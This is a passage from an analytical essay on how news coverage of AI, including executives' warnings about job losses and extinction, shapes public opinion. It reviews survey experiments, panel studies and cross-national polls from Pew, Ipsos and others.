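Executives have many chances to make such statements. Sanchis found that chief executives made up 30% of the commentators in AI coverage in the first half of 2026 and other senior executives another 25%, compared with 14% for academics and 1% for unions. Among the leading individual commentators, Elon Musk had a 30% share, Altman 28% and Amodei 17%. So the British finding that industry supplies much of the news about AI still seems to hold, and on a larger scale.

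### Who is to blame for the alarm

Freethink blames journalists and AI safety campaigners. It argues that journalists prefer bad news partly because it attracts readers. The *Guardian* example suggests as much, and an essay in the *Financial Times* about the race to "God-like AI" was the most read story on the paper's site that day. A more respectable reason is accountability, since congratulating a company on its AI holds nobody to account, as Ryan Heath, who covered AI for Axios, told Freethink.

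Freethink criticises the campaigners over their money and influence. It traces much of the talk of extinction to the overlapping movements of rationality, which grew up around online forums about clear thinking, and effective altruism, which tries to work out how to do the most good. A few very rich donors have funded hundreds of organisations that work on existential risk from AI. Freethink complains that reporters quote these organisations without saying who funds them or what they believe.

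Readers would benefit from knowing this, but a claim about extinction can be true whoever pays for the research. The theory also doesn't explain why the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the 2023 statement, though Freethink notes that the same movements have influenced several AI companies. If campaigners had taken over the coverage of AI, more than one article in 36 would probably mention existential risk. Freethink itself says that by the time it was writing, the mood had shifted from seeing AI as a threat towards seeing it as an opportunity.

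Others blame the companies. Tangermann (2026), in *The AI Industry Has Fumbled Its Public Image*, argues that the industry had an attractive story to tell, about machines doing the drudgery and people doing what they love, but spoiled it with fearmongering and out-of-touch outbursts. A more cynical version of this argument is that companies use fear as advertising, since a product that could replace half of all junior office workers must be very good. Amodei gave his warning to Axios within days of Anthropic launching a new model.

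Defenders of the companies can point to Sanchis's finding that coverage featuring chief executives was more positive than coverage featuring any other group of commentators. Coverage featuring journalists was the most negative. Marketing-Interactive, citing CARMA's figures for 2025, reported that fear and resistance came mainly from creators, though Sanchis found creators in only 3% of commentary.

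The companies' best defence is that the leaders may believe their own warnings. An executive who expects mass unemployment and keeps quiet would deserve more blame than one who frightens people by warning them. Many of the company researchers that Field and colleagues interviewed were alarmed in private, when they had nothing to sell to the interviewer. The theory that companies use fear as advertising is also hard to reconcile with Tangermann's complaint that the industry has ruined its own image. Both could be right if the warnings impress investors and corporate customers but put everyone else off.

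The two sides are partly talking about different stories. Campaigners wrote the extinction statement, and editors found it hard to ignore because company heads had signed it. Campaigners for AI safety had little to do with the coverage of jobs. Amodei made the jobs forecast, and the word "bloodbath" came from the headline.

Layoffs also produce alarming news about jobs. Sanchis found that 11% of the coverage of chief executives and AI in early 2026 was about layoffs, at companies including Meta, Amazon and Salesforce. More than half of those articles were negative, and 18% were positive. Many of the executives talked about retraining and higher productivity, but the headlines were about the job cuts, which would have been news even without executives' predictions about AI.

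## Experiments on headlines about job loss and existential threat

People who read Axios's "A white-collar bloodbath" may well be more worried about AI than people who skipped it. That wouldn't show that the article worried them, because people who are already worried are more likely to click on such a headline.

A survey experiment gets round this by letting chance decide who reads what. Suppose a researcher recruits 2,000 people and tosses a coin for each. Those who get heads read the article, those who get tails read nothing, and then everyone answers the same question. A coin toss has no connection with anyone's job, age or mood, so the two groups should be alike on average, even in ways that nobody thought to measure. Any sizeable difference in their answers must then come from the article:

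effect = average answer of people who read the text − average answer of people who didn't

If 48% of the readers and 40% of the others expect AI to be bad for the country, the effect is 8 points. Chance alone could make groups of this size differ by about 4 points, so this difference is probably real.

Random assignment is usually impossible with real news, as the political scientist Gary King points out in a lecture, *How the News Media Activate Public Expression and Influence National Agendas* (King, 2018). Almost all experiments on AI news therefore take place inside surveys, where people read what a researcher gives them.

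### Headlines about catastrophe

The main test of headlines about existential risk is *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025). Hoes and Gilardi ran three experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, 9,300 in the United States and 1,500 in the United Kingdom. The participants were an opt-in sample from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered the experiments, recording their hypotheses before collecting the data.

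One group read five headlines, each with the article's opening lines, about AI as a catastrophic threat. A second group read about harms AI is causing now, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read no headlines. The headlines were real ones that ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of the *New York Times*, so that their style would not differ between groups.

Participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how significant they would be if they happened. The table shows how the headlines about catastrophe changed the ratings.

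| Rating | Experiment | Effect | Scale | Adjusted P value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI could cause existential risks | First | +0.28 | 1 to 5 | below 0.01 |
| | Third | +0.25 | 1 to 5 | 0.01 |
| | Third | +0.31 | 1 to 10 | 0.25 |
| AI could cause present harms | First | +0.18 | 1 to 5 | below 0.01 |
| | Third | +0.12 | 1 to 5 | 0.22 |
| | Third | +0.14 | 1 to 10 | 0.56 |
| Present harms are likely | Second | +0.36 | 1 to 10 | 0.37 |
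| | Third | +0.07 | 1 to 10 | 0.71 |
| Present harms would have a large impact | Second | −0.42 | 1 to 10 | 0.051 |
| | Third | +0.11 | 1 to 10 | 0.67 |

The last column adjusts for the number of tests. Hoes and Gilardi tested 69 hypotheses, and even if the headlines had no effect, three or four would probably pass the usual 5% threshold by chance.

Reading five frightening headlines in a row made people slightly more inclined to think that AI could cause a catastrophe. The effect was 0.28 points on a five-point scale, or about 7% of the scale's range.

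Concern about present harms mostly stayed the same or rose. In the second experiment, however, people who had read about catastrophe thought present harms would matter less, with a fall of 0.42. That result narrowly missed the significance threshold, and on its own it would be a reason to take seriously the idea that reading about catastrophe distracts people from present harms. But the third experiment did not reproduce it. That experiment's published figures imply a 95% confidence interval from about −0.2 to +0.4, so a fall as large as 0.42 is unlikely.

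In every group, including the one that had just read about catastrophe, people thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and that present harms were more likely. They rated the impact of the two about equally, which is surprising because a catastrophe for humanity should have a greater impact than a biased decision. Perhaps people give lower impact ratings to things they don't expect to happen. If so, the ratings of capability, likelihood and impact overlap more than Hoes and Gilardi intended.

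### Whether warnings of extinction distract from present harms

Hoes and Gilardi designed their experiments to test a common complaint about warnings of AI catastrophe. In 2023 an editorial in *Nature* urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. *Big bang, low bar*, a paper about how the public discusses extreme risks, quotes its view that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". A week after the editorial, the *Washington Post* ran a similar piece about elite universities. It quoted critics who thought people worried about AI were obsessed with one kind of catastrophe and ignored many others.

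The complaint could be about readers or about institutions. If it is about readers, people who read about extinction should care less about bias or false information afterwards. The experiments are fairly good evidence that this doesn't happen. In the University of Zurich's announcement of the study, Hoes concludes only that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of present ones.

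An institution can do less about a problem even if its staff worry about it as much as before. For example, a regulator with ten staff might move three of them from investigating biased hiring software to planning for a catastrophe. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this distinction, pointing out that Hoes and Gilardi's result is little evidence about funding, expertise or what regulators pay attention to. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can obscure documented harms.

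Newspapers also have limited space, so stories about extinction may replace stories about bias. If that went on for a year, readers might gradually worry less about bias because they heard less about it, and an experiment that lasts a few minutes couldn't detect the change.

The argument about institutions has gaps too. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) analyzes it step by step. One version is that talk of existential risk creates hype and investment, which draw attention away from present harms. But the success of ChatGPT could explain both the investment and the talk of risk. Even if the talk attracted investors, it isn't clear that investment makes anyone ignore present harms. According to the paper, a stronger complaint is that technology executives resist regulation while recommending that companies regulate themselves, although executives could do that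 without mentioning extinction.

Some campaigners have the opposite worry, that warnings of extinction don't attract enough attention. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that such warnings have failed to produce lasting public pressure, partly because people avoid thinking about death. They tested messages on 1,063 people and recommend talking about nearer harms, such as lost jobs and damage to relationships and mental health. They want to mobilize the public, so they had a stake in finding a message that works, but their advice fits Hoes and Gilardi's finding that people worry more about present harms.

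### Longer texts have larger effects

Early work suggested that a short message about AI has little effect on support for it. *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021) reports a March 2020 survey of 1,936 American adults from a nationally representative panel. Some read a sentence about AI making people safer and improving lives, some read that it "could spell the end of humanity", and others read both sentences or neither. Support for AI, on a scale from 0 to 4, averaged 2.59 after the hopeful sentence, 2.41 after the frightening one, 2.55 after both and 2.50 after neither. Only the difference between the hopeful and the frightening sentence was statistically significant.

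Bingaman and colleagues also showed people pictures of either voice assistants, friendly robots or killer machines from films such as *The Terminator*. The pictures had no clear effect by themselves, but they mattered in combination with the text. Support was highest (2.70) among people who saw the hopeful sentence with the voice assistants, and lowest (2.22) among those who saw the frightening sentence with the killer machines. A picture from *The Terminator* may have little effect without text that gives it a meaning, even though people often mention the film when they explain their fears about AI.

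An American experiment in May 2024 used mock news articles of about 400 words and found much larger effects. One article described better diagnoses, more efficient work, safer streets and personal tutoring for schoolchildren. The other covered the same subjects pessimistically. About 3,000 people then rated AI's future impact on five areas of life, including jobs and health care, on a scale from 1 to 7. The positive article raised the average rating by 0.40 points and the negative one lowered it by 0.80. The negative article also increased support for regulation and slightly reduced trust in science, while the positive one affected neither.

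The researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, but this filter didn't apply to the control group, which had no article to read. The people left in the two article groups may therefore have been more patient, which weakens comparisons with the control group. The two article groups differed by 1.2 points, and that comparison is more reliable.

If a negative article has twice the effect of a positive one, it takes two positive articles to offset each negative one. In Sanchis's worldwide figures for early 2026, the ratio of positive to negative articles was about 1.7, down from more than four in 2025. Effects from a single experiment won't add up this neatly, but mostly positive coverage could still make people more pessimistic.

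In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026), 97 Americans read excerpts from three published articles about catastrophic risks, one of which compared AI's potential power to that of nuclear weapons. Afterward, they viewed AI's impact on society less positively. The evidence for this change was very strong, because the data fit a change about 147,000 times better than no change. This ratio, called a Bayes factor, doesn't measure how large the change was. For whether people expected AI to replace workers, the data fit no change seven times better than a change.

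The 97 readers also lost confidence in safety testing. This finding is less secure because Hou and colleagues asked everyone different questions about testing before and after the articles, and the later questions may have drawn gloomier answers. They also compared the readers' answers with their earlier ones, not with those of a randomly chosen group who read something else. Some people may have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

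In the main part of the study, the other 718 participants were randomly assigned to read neutral explanations of AI systems with or without human-like wording, such as how the systems "think". On nearly every question, the evidence favoured no difference between the two versions. Hou and colleagues conclude that content probably matters more than wording. This supports Scheufele and Tewksbury's complaint about framing research, because most of the experiments on AI news that found clear effects changed the facts and predictions as well as their presentation.

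### Texts about job loss

A warning that AI will soon take people's jobs had surprisingly little effect in a 2024 experiment by the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang. According to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), 2,440 American adults read that experts expected AI to be able to replace workers from software engineers to nurses. Three groups read that this would happen by a particular year (2026, 2030 or 2060), and a fourth was given no date. The date had little effect on when people expected job losses or whether they supported remedies such as retraining.

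Only the 2060 date clearly increased worry about losing a job. Menon and Zhang suggest that people found it more credible than the earlier dates. That is plausible, since a prediction for 2026 may have sounded like hype in March 2024. But the study tested three dates and several outcomes, so the result could also be due to chance. If credibility is the reason, an extreme forecast by a chief executive could worry people less than a cautious one.

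A much larger experiment found bigger effects, though it used politicians' statements instead of news. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, a working paper from the Rockwool Foundation Berlin, surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Participants read either a three-paragraph statement by an invented politician or no statement. One politician predicted that AI would bring new jobs and higher productivity, another predicted fewer jobs and worse conditions, and a third combined both views. Each also promised matching policies, so the statements mixed a forecast about AI with a political programme.

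The table shows the effects in percentage points, compared with people who read no statement.

| Outcome | Optimistic | Balanced | Pessimistic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wants politicians to intervene on AI and automation | −2.6 | +4.0 | +6.7 |
| Mentions job losses when giving reasons | −2.9 | +5.5 | +12.1 |
| Willing to sign a petition | −3.0 | −3.5 | no clear effect |

The 12.1-point effect is among the largest in these experiments, but people gave their reasons immediately after reading about job losses, so some may have repeated the politician's argument without adopting it. Battiston and colleagues found no significant differences between the groups in how likely people thought they were to lose their own job to the technology.

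The pessimistic statement made people more likely to want some government action, but it didn't clearly move them towards the policies the politician favoured. All three statements, even the optimistic one, slightly increased support for redistribution and spending on education. The pessimistic statement had no clear effect on people's willingness to sign a petition.

For *Perceiving AI as labor-replacing reduces democratic legitimacy*, Granulo, Raff and Fuchs (2026) ran experiments with 1,202 people in the United Kingdom and 1,200 in the United States. They described AI to some participants as replacing labour and to others as creating it. Those told that AI replaces labour thought that trust in democracy would suffer more, and they were less willing to take part in political decisions about AI. Because the experiments compared these two descriptions with each other, either one could have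 caused the difference. In LMU's press release, *Perception of AI influences attitudes toward democracy*, Granulo suggests that telling people they can shape AI's future through democratic choices might change their beliefs about jobs.

People can also notice that an article is negative without changing their minds. Brauner, Glawe and Ziefle (2026) measured the two separately in *Media Framing Moderates Risk-Benefit Perceptions and Value Tradeoffs in Human-Robot Collaboration*. They showed about 1,150 people, chosen to match Germany's working population by age and sex, one of six short newspaper articles about robots that work alongside people in factories. Each article was positive or negative about jobs, safety or workers' independence. The negative article on jobs predicted job losses of 25% in car manufacturing and 30% in the chemical industry.

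Participants rated the article first and the robots second. Whether the article was positive or negative accounted for about 38% of the variation in how people rated the article, but only 5% of the variation in how they judged the robots. On a 0 to 100 scale, readers of a positive article rated the robots' overall value at 60.0, and readers of a negative one at 56.8. The difference was 5.6 points for the robots' safety and 2.0 for their benefits. People may therefore find a headline about AI frightening without changing their opinion of AI much.

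### The messenger and first-hand experience

Mitts and Raviv (2024), in *How Media Coverage and Elite Communication Shape Public Opinion on AI Regulation*, designed an experiment to separate the effect of a message's content from that of its source. They first analysed American coverage of AI and what political and other elites tell the public about it. Then, in a representative national survey, they randomly varied the content and source of messages about racial bias in automated decisions, automation at work, and the social effects of large language models, and measured support for regulating AI.

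This distinction matters because many alarming stories quote company leaders. If a warning from Dario Amodei worries people more than the same words from a reporter, then his decision to speak affects public worry, as does the editor's choice of headline. A separate experiment, on AI's effects on the environment, found very little difference between messages delivered by a scientist and by a journalist, but that comparison did not include a chief executive warning about his own product.

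Margalit and Raviv compared how information and personal experience affect opinions of AI. They randomly gave more than 1,500 workers either a human boss or an AI "boss" that assigned their tasks, and surveyed them three times. Working for the AI affected how well people did their tasks but not their opinion of using AI for public decisions. Information about the technology did change their opinion, even when the information conflicted with their own experience.

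This result counts against the idea that the gap exists because insiders' daily experience of AI protects them from alarming news. If people trust what they read over what they have seen, an engineer might be as easy to persuade as anyone else. But participants did only a few tasks for an AI boss, which is far less experience than years of building AI, and they gave opinions about government decisions, not society in general.

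### Reading in an experiment and reading at home

Most of these researchers made sure that participants paid attention. Battiston and colleagues required them to answer questions about the politician's statement correctly before continuing, and Hou and colleagues excluded 85 of 900 responses because of low scores on a reading test. This is good practice for measuring how a text affects people who read it, but many people don't read about AI at all. In a follow-up by Battiston and colleagues, only about 40% said they had read at least one article or blog post about AI or automation. If the pessimistic statement had reached only that 40%, its effect on the whole public would have been under three points instead of 6.7.

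The mix of texts is unrealistic too. Hoes and Gilardi's participants saw only five headlines, all about catastrophe, although existential risk was rare in the coverage that Allaham and colleagues analysed. Outside the experiment, most readers would also come across hopeful stories, which might offset some of the fear.

Bingaman and colleagues tested that possibility by showing some people both sentences. This group's average support fell between that of the two groups shown only one sentence, but didn't differ significantly from either. The balanced politician in Battiston and colleagues' experiment also gave both sides, but the effects on demand for government action were closer to the pessimistic politician's. Because the two experiments had different outcomes, they don't settle whether good news cancels out bad.

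Most of the experiments measured opinions within minutes, but Battiston and colleagues questioned 2,991 of their participants again about two months later and found no remaining differences in policy views between the groups. Much had happened in between, including an American presidential election and the fall of the German government.

The follow-up was too small to rule out a lasting effect. If the 2,991 people were spread evenly over the four groups, the difference between any two groups has a margin of error of about five points, so a third or even half of the original 6.7-point effect could have persisted undetected. Still, the result suggests that the effect of a single text wears off, and that news would need to keep repeating its message to have a lasting influence.

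### Whether insiders would react differently

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that shows alarming AI news to tech workers or AI company staff, so it is hard to tell whether they react to such news differently from the public.

*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* shows what such an experiment could look like. It asked both AI researchers and members of the public to imagine working at a technology company whose largest AI model had, they believed, come to have experiences of its own. Some read that the company had safeguards against the model suffering, some that it had none, and some read nothing more. The information changed people's answers, and the researchers' answers differed from the public's by an average of 0.29 points. Neither result shows whether the information affected one group more than the other. Testing that requires comparing the two effects:

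change in the gap = effect of the text on insiders − effect of the text on the public

If a frightening article lowered the share of optimists by five points among insiders and ten among the public, the gap would grow by five points.

A small study suggests that people who know more about AI risk may react less to warnings about it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) surveyed the audience before and after a talk at Harvard in which Soares argued that advanced AI could cause human extinction. Among the 89 people who answered both times, the average estimate of the chance of extinction or a similar disaster rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Nine of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject raised their estimate and none lowered it, while none of the ten self-described experts raised theirs and two lowered it.

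The experts had presumably heard the arguments before, and so have most people at AI companies. But people who go to a talk about extinction aren't typical, and their starting estimate was far above the 5% median in a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The study also had no control group, and the talk's speaker and moderator wrote it.

Battiston and colleagues' results suggest instead that bad news about jobs could narrow the gap between insiders and the public. The pessimistic and balanced statements increased concern about job losses mostly among people who started out optimistic about AI and work. People who were already pessimistic had less room to become more so. Insiders are more optimistic than the public, so if they reacted like the optimists in this experiment, such news would increase their concern more than the public's.

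### The size of the effects next to the size of the gap

The experiments used different scales, so comparing their effects with Pew's 39-point gap requires an assumption. The one used here is that each group's views of AI form a bell curve of the same width, and that people tell Pew they expect a positive effect when their view is above a certain point, which is the same for both groups. For 56% of the experts and 17% of the public to be above that point, the centres of the two curves must be about 1.1 standard deviations apart.

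The experiments' effects can be expressed on the same scale. For the mock articles, this requires a second assumption, that the answers had a standard deviation of about 1.5 points, which would be typical of a seven-point scale. The last column of the table shows how many percentage points an effect of that size would add to the public's 17% if it made people more optimistic.

| Comparison | Effect in standard deviations | Equivalent on Pew's question |
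| --- | --- | --- |
| Negative mock article and no article | 0.53 | 17 points |
| Hopeful and frightening sentences (Bingaman and colleagues) | 0.17 | 5 points |
| Positive and negative articles about factory robots (Brauner and colleagues) | 0.16 | 4 points |

If everyone in the public, but none of the experts, had just read the most effective article in these experiments, removing its effect would raise the public's 17% to about 34% and shrink the gap from 39 points to 22. Even in this extreme case, the article would explain less than half of the gap. The two smaller effects would explain at most about an eighth of it.

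If the experts had also read the article, and it had shifted their views by as many standard deviations as the public's, the gap would have narrowed from 39 points to about 28. The share of optimists would have fallen from 17% to about 7% among the public and from 56% to about 35% among the experts. The public's share would have fallen by fewer points because few of its members were optimistic before reading. The same news would widen the gap on this question only if it affected the public considerably more than the experts.

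These calculations can't give an upper limit on the effect of news coverage, because the control groups in the experiments had already seen years of it. The experiments measure only the effect of one more article. If earlier stories had already convinced most Americans that AI threatens jobs, another story would change little, and their beliefs would seem as hard to change as they did to Menon and Zhang. To measure the effect of the earlier coverage, researchers would need to compare people, countries or periods with different amounts of it.

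## News exposure and opinion across people, countries and years

Studies that compare people, countries or years with different amounts or kinds of coverage, unlike experiments, capture the influence of real news over long periods. But the people, countries and years also differ in other ways, which could explain any difference in opinion.

### People who follow technology news

The 1,936 participants in the March 2020 survey that Bingaman and colleagues used for their experiment also answered questions about their media habits. The researchers questioned 1,205 of them again that autumn and published the results in *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* (Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues, 2022). They measured support for AI on a scale from 0 to 4 by averaging answers about developing AI, funding research on it and banning it.

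People who followed technology news more often were more supportive of AI. Participants reported how often they followed it on a four-point scale, from hardly ever to almost daily. In March, each step up this scale was associated with 0.11 points more support, after controlling for sex, education, income, party and other traits.

This is the opposite of what we would expect if alarming news were driving the public away from AI, but news about AI wasn't mostly alarming in 2020. Brewer and colleagues examined 114 stories from large American newspapers and broadcasters, and found that 55% presented AI as a source of progress and 33% as a danger that could get out of control.

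The 0.11 doesn't show that news changed anyone's mind, because people choose what to read. A translator who is afraid of losing her work to AI may seek out stories about layoffs, and a man who already likes technology may read more news about it. In a survey of both kinds of people, the two patterns could cancel out and hide a real effect.

Asking the same people twice makes it possible to allow for their earlier opinions. Leaving out the other traits, Brewer and colleagues' result was roughly

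autumn support = constant + 0.48 × March support + 0.10 × technology news

Suppose two people gave the same answers in March, but one followed technology news nearly every day and the other hardly ever. They are three steps apart on the news scale, so the equation predicts that the first will be 0.3 points more supportive by the autumn, a little over a quarter of a standard deviation.

This is better evidence than the March figures alone, but it doesn't completely solve the problem. Three questions measure a person's attitude imperfectly, so the keen news reader may have liked AI more in March than her answers showed. Some of that unmeasured enthusiasm would then look like an effect of news in the equation. People who enjoy technology may also have come to like AI more whatever they read.

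Brewer and colleagues also asked people in March what first came to mind when they thought of AI. About 13% mentioned a danger and 9% mentioned progress, whereas progress was more common than danger in the news. Among the dangers, 56 people mentioned AI taking over or ending the world, and 38 mentioned job losses. Concerns about control also ranked ahead of jobs in Pew's later open question, so the coverage that followed ChatGPT didn't create this order. People who followed technology news were more likely to mention both dangers and progress. News may therefore give people more to say about AI without making them all more positive or all more negative.

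### A Dutch test with real articles

A Dutch study came closer to measuring what people had read. For *The next media-fueled moral technology panic?*, Dubèl, Wolfers and colleagues (2025) collected 2,056 articles about ChatGPT that 11 news outlets published between January and October 2023. They used software to rate the tone of each sentence about ChatGPT, and surveyed a panel of Dutch adults four times over the same months. For each person and each survey, they calculated

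exposure to tone = sum over outlets of (days a week the person uses the outlet × its number of ChatGPT articles × their average tone)

The researchers counted only articles from the four weeks before each survey, so the news came before the opinion. Like Brewer and colleagues, they controlled for each person's previous answers.

Coverage made people aware of ChatGPT. Among those who hadn't heard of it, the model predicted that 54% with high exposure (one standard deviation above average) would learn about it by the next survey, compared with 45% with low exposure (one standard deviation below). But the tone of the articles had no clear effect on whether people thought ChatGPT would make society better or worse, and people did not expect a larger effect on society after reading more strongly worded coverage.

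This is consistent with agenda-setting without persuasion, but the tone of each outlet's coverage was stable during those ten months, which would make any effect of tone hard to detect. Dubèl and colleagues also asked about reading habits only once and couldn't tell which articles people had opened. They controlled for how much people used television, YouTube, Twitter and TikTok, but didn't analyse the content about ChatGPT that appeared there.

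Opinion in the panel became slightly more positive during 2023, though it may have started from a low point. *Has the AI Revolution Started Yet?* surveyed 1,489 Dutch adults in the early months of ChatGPT and found that, on average, they expected it to have a large, negative impact. Only one in ten had used it, and use was the main predictor of a positive view.

### Newer surveys and the role of trust

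More recent surveys also give little support to the idea that people who follow more news are gloomier about AI. *Ingredients of a confusing cocktail* (2026) finds that people who used social media or liberal mass media more had more positive opinions of AI, while people with more scientific knowledge had more negative ones. Trust in AI companies and in science predicted opinion better than media use did.

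The average can hide differences between groups. *In AI We Trust* (2025), which uses a nationally representative American survey, found that the link between people's media diets and their trust in those responsible for managing AI differed significantly between liberals and conservatives. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, describes an American survey by Nah and colleagues in which use of AI news was associated with both more trust and more fear. A single question about whether people are positive or negative about AI could miss both effects.

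Most of these are one-time surveys, so they can't separate the effect of news on people's opinions from the effect of those opinions on the news people choose. Their results fit TechEquity's finding that some of the heaviest news consumers in California were unusually positive about AI. None of them rules out that particular stories frighten people, because enthusiasts may read so much about AI that they outnumber the frightened people among heavy readers.

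### Science fiction and conversation

Brewer and colleagues found that people who watched more science fiction were no more or less supportive of AI in March than people who watched less, and that their support changed no differently by the autumn. If films about rebellious machines made people fear AI, these viewers should have been more hostile to it. Talking about technology with friends, family or colleagues also didn't predict a change in support.

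The three habits did matter in combination. The table shows the support for AI that the model predicted for the autumn, on the scale from 0 to 4.

| Among people who | Comparison | Predicted support |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Never follow technology news | Never or regularly watch science fiction | 2.33 or 2.40 |
| Regularly follow technology news | Never or regularly watch science fiction | 2.30 or 2.89 |
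| Never follow technology news | Never or regularly talk about technology | 2.39 or 2.28 |
| Regularly follow technology news | Never or regularly talk about technology | 2.36 or 2.70 |
| Never watch science fiction | Never or regularly talk about technology | 2.59 or 2.48 |
| Regularly watch science fiction | Never or regularly talk about technology | 2.65 or 1.77 |

Science fiction was associated with more support for AI among people who also followed the news. Brewer and colleagues suggest that the mostly positive coverage made the friendly machines in films seem more plausible and the menacing ones less so. But science fiction fans who often talked about technology became much less supportive, perhaps because people would rather talk about murderous computers than helpful ones.

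The differences look large because the table compares extremes, and few people do two of these things nearly every day. Together, the three combinations explained less than one percentage point of the variation in support. These results are a reason to doubt that films alone made the public afraid of AI, though decades of films could have given viewers and non-viewers the same impression of AI.

### Why some countries are more hopeful

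The polling company Ipsos surveys people in about 30 countries about AI every year. Its *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) reports that people in Asia and Latin America are on average more likely to be excited about AI and to think it has more benefits than drawbacks, while people in Europe and North America are more likely to be nervous. Across the 32 countries surveyed, almost as many people are excited as nervous, and many are both.

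Poushter, Fagan and Corichi (2025), in *How People Around the World View AI*, report that more people were concerned than excited in Pew's international survey, a gloomier result than Ipsos's. Different questions may explain part of the gap. Ipsos asks about excitement and nervousness separately, so the same person can agree to both, while Pew asks which feeling is stronger.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives more detail from Ipsos's 2025 survey of 23,216 adults. People in China and Indonesia were the most excited, and fewer than half in either country were nervous. In the United States, 33% of respondents thought AI would make their own job better, compared with an average of 40% across all countries.

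This seems to match the tone of the news in some regions, but less well in Latin America. Piper and Pearman found that North American stories about AI were more than twice as likely to be negative as stories from China, India and the Middle East. But their study compared only four regions, so a match could easily arise by chance. The Brazilian newspaper that Magalhães and Smit studied compared AI to nuclear weapons and climate change, as the *New York Times* did, yet Latin Americans are among the more hopeful people in Ipsos's surveys.

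Stanford HAI reports that the share of Indians who felt nervous about AI rose by 14 points between 2024 and 2025, the sharpest rise in any country, while the share who felt excited rose by two. Unless Indian coverage became much more negative in that year, something other than news must have made more people nervous.

The economy is one rival explanation. Ipsos' *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands*, about the 2025 survey, says excitement about AI seems tied to countries' economic outlooks. People whose incomes have grown for twenty years may expect a new technology to bring further improvement, while people whose town lost its factories may expect AI to eliminate office jobs there too.

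Trust in government is another explanation for the differences between countries. Only 31% of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share in any country surveyed, according to Stanford HAI. The average was 54%, and it was 76% in Indonesia and 81% in Singapore. People who expect their government to prevent the worst harms have less reason to fear AI, even if they read the same news. Singapore is already rich, so its optimism is hard to attribute to a poor country's hopes of catching up.

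People in the more hopeful countries may also know AI better, or think they do. *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) found that people in advanced economies report less AI training and literacy than people in emerging ones. According to Stanford HAI, the same global study found that over 80% of employees in India, China and Nigeria regularly used AI at work, compared with about half in most North American and European countries. But the survey was online, and its Nigerian respondents were more urban and educated than Nigerians in general, so some of the optimism in emerging economies may reflect who answers online surveys there.

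With only about 30 countries, and with growth, trust, training and positive news often occurring together, a simple ranking can't separate these explanations. Tracking changes within each country would be better, because a country's political system and culture change slowly while its news can change in months. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025) asked people in Argentina, Denmark, France, Japan, Britain and the United States about AI's use and likely effects, a year after a first survey in the same six countries, and found that use of generative AI had increased substantially. To build on these surveys, a researcher could measure each country's coverage in both years and check whether opinion worsened most in the countries where coverage did.

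O'Donovan and colleagues found that AI researchers in Britain gave much the same answers as those elsewhere. If researchers' views vary little between countries while the public's vary a lot, the gap between the two should be smaller in places like Indonesia than in the United States. No survey of AI experts and the public in Indonesia seems to have tested this.

### The American jump of 2023

Pew's yearly question about excitement and concern over AI is the best record of how American opinion has changed. The table shows the percentage of each age group that was more concerned than excited (McClain and Park, 2026, *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*). The last column shows how many adults had used ChatGPT (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026, *Americans and AI 2026*).

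| Year | All adults | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over | Used ChatGPT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2021 | 37 | 31 | 34 | 41 | 43 | – |
| 2022 | 38 | 29 | 34 | 43 | 45 | – |
| 2023 | 52 | 42 | 48 | 59 | 61 | 18 |
| 2024 | 51 | 39 | 47 | 56 | 59 | 23 |
| 2025 | 50 | 47 | 48 | 52 | 56 | 34 |
| 2026 | 52 | 55 | 51 | 47 | 59 | 44 |

Concern rose by 15 points between 2021 and 2026, and 14 of those points came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. Between those two surveys, ChatGPT spread, news outlets published many stories about it, and millions of people tried it. Any of these could have caused the rise.

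First-hand use can't explain much of the 14-point rise in concern among adults, though. Only 18% of them had used ChatGPT by 2023. For users alone to account for the rise, nearly four in five of them would have had to become more concerned than excited. That is very unlikely, because people who use AI tend to be more positive about it. Most of the newly concerned must have been people who had only heard about ChatGPT, from the news, social media or someone they knew.

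This is some of the better evidence that second-hand information changed American opinion, but the information wasn't necessarily alarmist. A calm report that a computer program can now write a decent essay might worry a teacher or a copywriter as much as a headline about the end of humanity. The news may have changed opinion mainly by telling people that something important had happened.

The rise in concern also came mostly from people who had been equally concerned and excited. Their share fell from 46% in 2022 to 36% in 2023, while the share who were more excited fell from 15% to 10%. Some people may have chosen the middle answer because they had no opinion, then formed one because of a year of heavy coverage.

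Other countries had a similar jump. In the Ipsos figures that Stanford HAI reproduces, the average share of people who said AI products made them nervous rose from 39% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, and was again 52% in 2025. The set of countries changed between years, so the comparison isn't exact. Still, a rise of about the same size around the world suggests a common cause, which can't be the American press's habit of negative reporting.

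### After 2023, young and old moved in opposite directions

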